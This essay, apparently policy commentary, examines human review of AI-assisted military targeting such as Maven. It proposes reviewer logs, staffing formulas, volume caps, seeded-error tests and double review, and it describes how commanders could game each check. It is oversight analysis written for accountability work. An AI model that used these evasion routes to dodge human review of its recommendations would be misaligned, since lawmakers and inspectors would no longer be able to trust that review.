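None of the Senate proposals limits the pace of operations or sets a minimum review time. Just Security notes that the US military tends to resist such limits. It also cites a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that Grok, a chatbot made by xAI, contributed to Maven workflows used to send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours in Iran. A commander could comply with most of the proposed rules at that pace even if no one had time for a real check.

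### Making the approval itself checkable

Investigators can check an approval more easily if the system logs what the reviewer opened and when they clicked. Maven's data tags might already allow such logging. The records that the Senate bill would require would mostly explain the machine's choice, so a log of the reviewer's actions would have to be a separate requirement.

Such a log would show which approvals were too fast for anyone to have reviewed the recommendation. But once officers knew that a superior was counting the files they opened, some would open every file without reading any of them. Logs are therefore most useful for identifying approvals where nobody opened a file.

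**Minimum staffing** would address the shortage of time directly. If each review should take *t* minutes, *N* items arrive every hour and reviewers should be busy no more than a share *u* of the time, the number of reviewers on duty has to be at least

$$k = \frac{N\,t}{60\,u}.$$

Two thousand targets in 96 hours is about 21 an hour. If each review took 12 minutes and reviewers were busy 80 percent of the time, a headquarters would need 6 reviewers on duty, or 18 across three shifts. If each review took an hour, it would need 27 on duty, or 81 across three shifts. Neither number looks impossible for the US military, though finding 81 people with the right skills might be difficult.

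Comparing the duty roster with the queue would show whether a headquarters had accepted more work than it could review. But the roster might include people who were busy with something else, and a commander could make any staff appear large enough by reducing the review time *t*. People who are not under pressure to produce targets should therefore set *t*, based on how long reviewers take to find known mistakes.

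The same calculation in reverse gives a **cap on volume**. Six reviewers who spend 12 minutes on each item and are busy 80 percent of the time could review 24 items an hour. Anything above that would wait or go to another team. A commander who wanted to exceed the staff's capacity would have to request an exception, which would make the choice visible.

Commanders could get around the rule by changing what counts as one item. The school and the 12 other structures that Amnesty counted at Minab could be reviewed as a single "naval compound". That would take 12 minutes, whereas reviewing each structure for 12 minutes would take more than two and a half hours. If the rule exempted urgent targets, staff could also avoid it by marking most targets as urgent. Recording how many items were exempted, and how many of those turned out to be urgent, would make this easier to notice.

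Seeding errors is the only one of these measures that directly tests whether reviewers catch known mistakes. The seeded errors should include the kind that has caused real disasters, such as an old military label on a building that recent images show to be a school. If reviewers caught 45 of 50 seeded errors, their true catch rate would probably be between 78 and 97 percent. A test of that size could reveal a staff that approves nearly everything, but not a modest decline from one month to the next.

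The test becomes a formality if testers plant easy mistakes because commanders want a good score. Reviewers may also learn to recognize planted items by details such as a missing file number. Outside testers could reduce both problems. Running the test on copies of real queues in a rehearsal system would avoid the risk that someone attacks a planted target, but reviewers would need to face the same workload and time pressure as in live operations.

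**Independent second reviewers** can also help estimate how many real errors both reviewers missed. Suppose two people separately check the same 500 recommendations. The first correctly identifies *a* errors, the second *b*, and *m* of these are the same errors. If they work independently and all errors are about equally hard to find, the total number of errors is roughly

$$\frac{a\,b}{m}.$$

If the first finds 12 errors, the second finds 10, and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 15. Together they have found 14, so about one error remains. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

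However, the result is misleading if the second reviewer copies the first. Both then report the same 12 errors, the estimated total is 12, and it looks as if they missed nothing. The same would happen if both relied on the same outdated database. If the reviewers agree almost perfectly, someone should check whether the second saw the first one's answers. Since double reviews take so much time, a headquarters could reserve them for a random sample and for the strikes likely to kill the most civilians if the target is wrong.

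How well all these measures work depends on who receives the results. A command that grades its own reviewers has a reason to prefer easy tests and generous definitions, especially during a war. An inspector general or a congressional committee could receive monthly review times, catch rates, staffing levels and exceptions to the cap without learning any target's location. The military could classify these figures if it thought they would help an enemy work out how fast its forces can strike, but lawmakers with security clearances could still see them.
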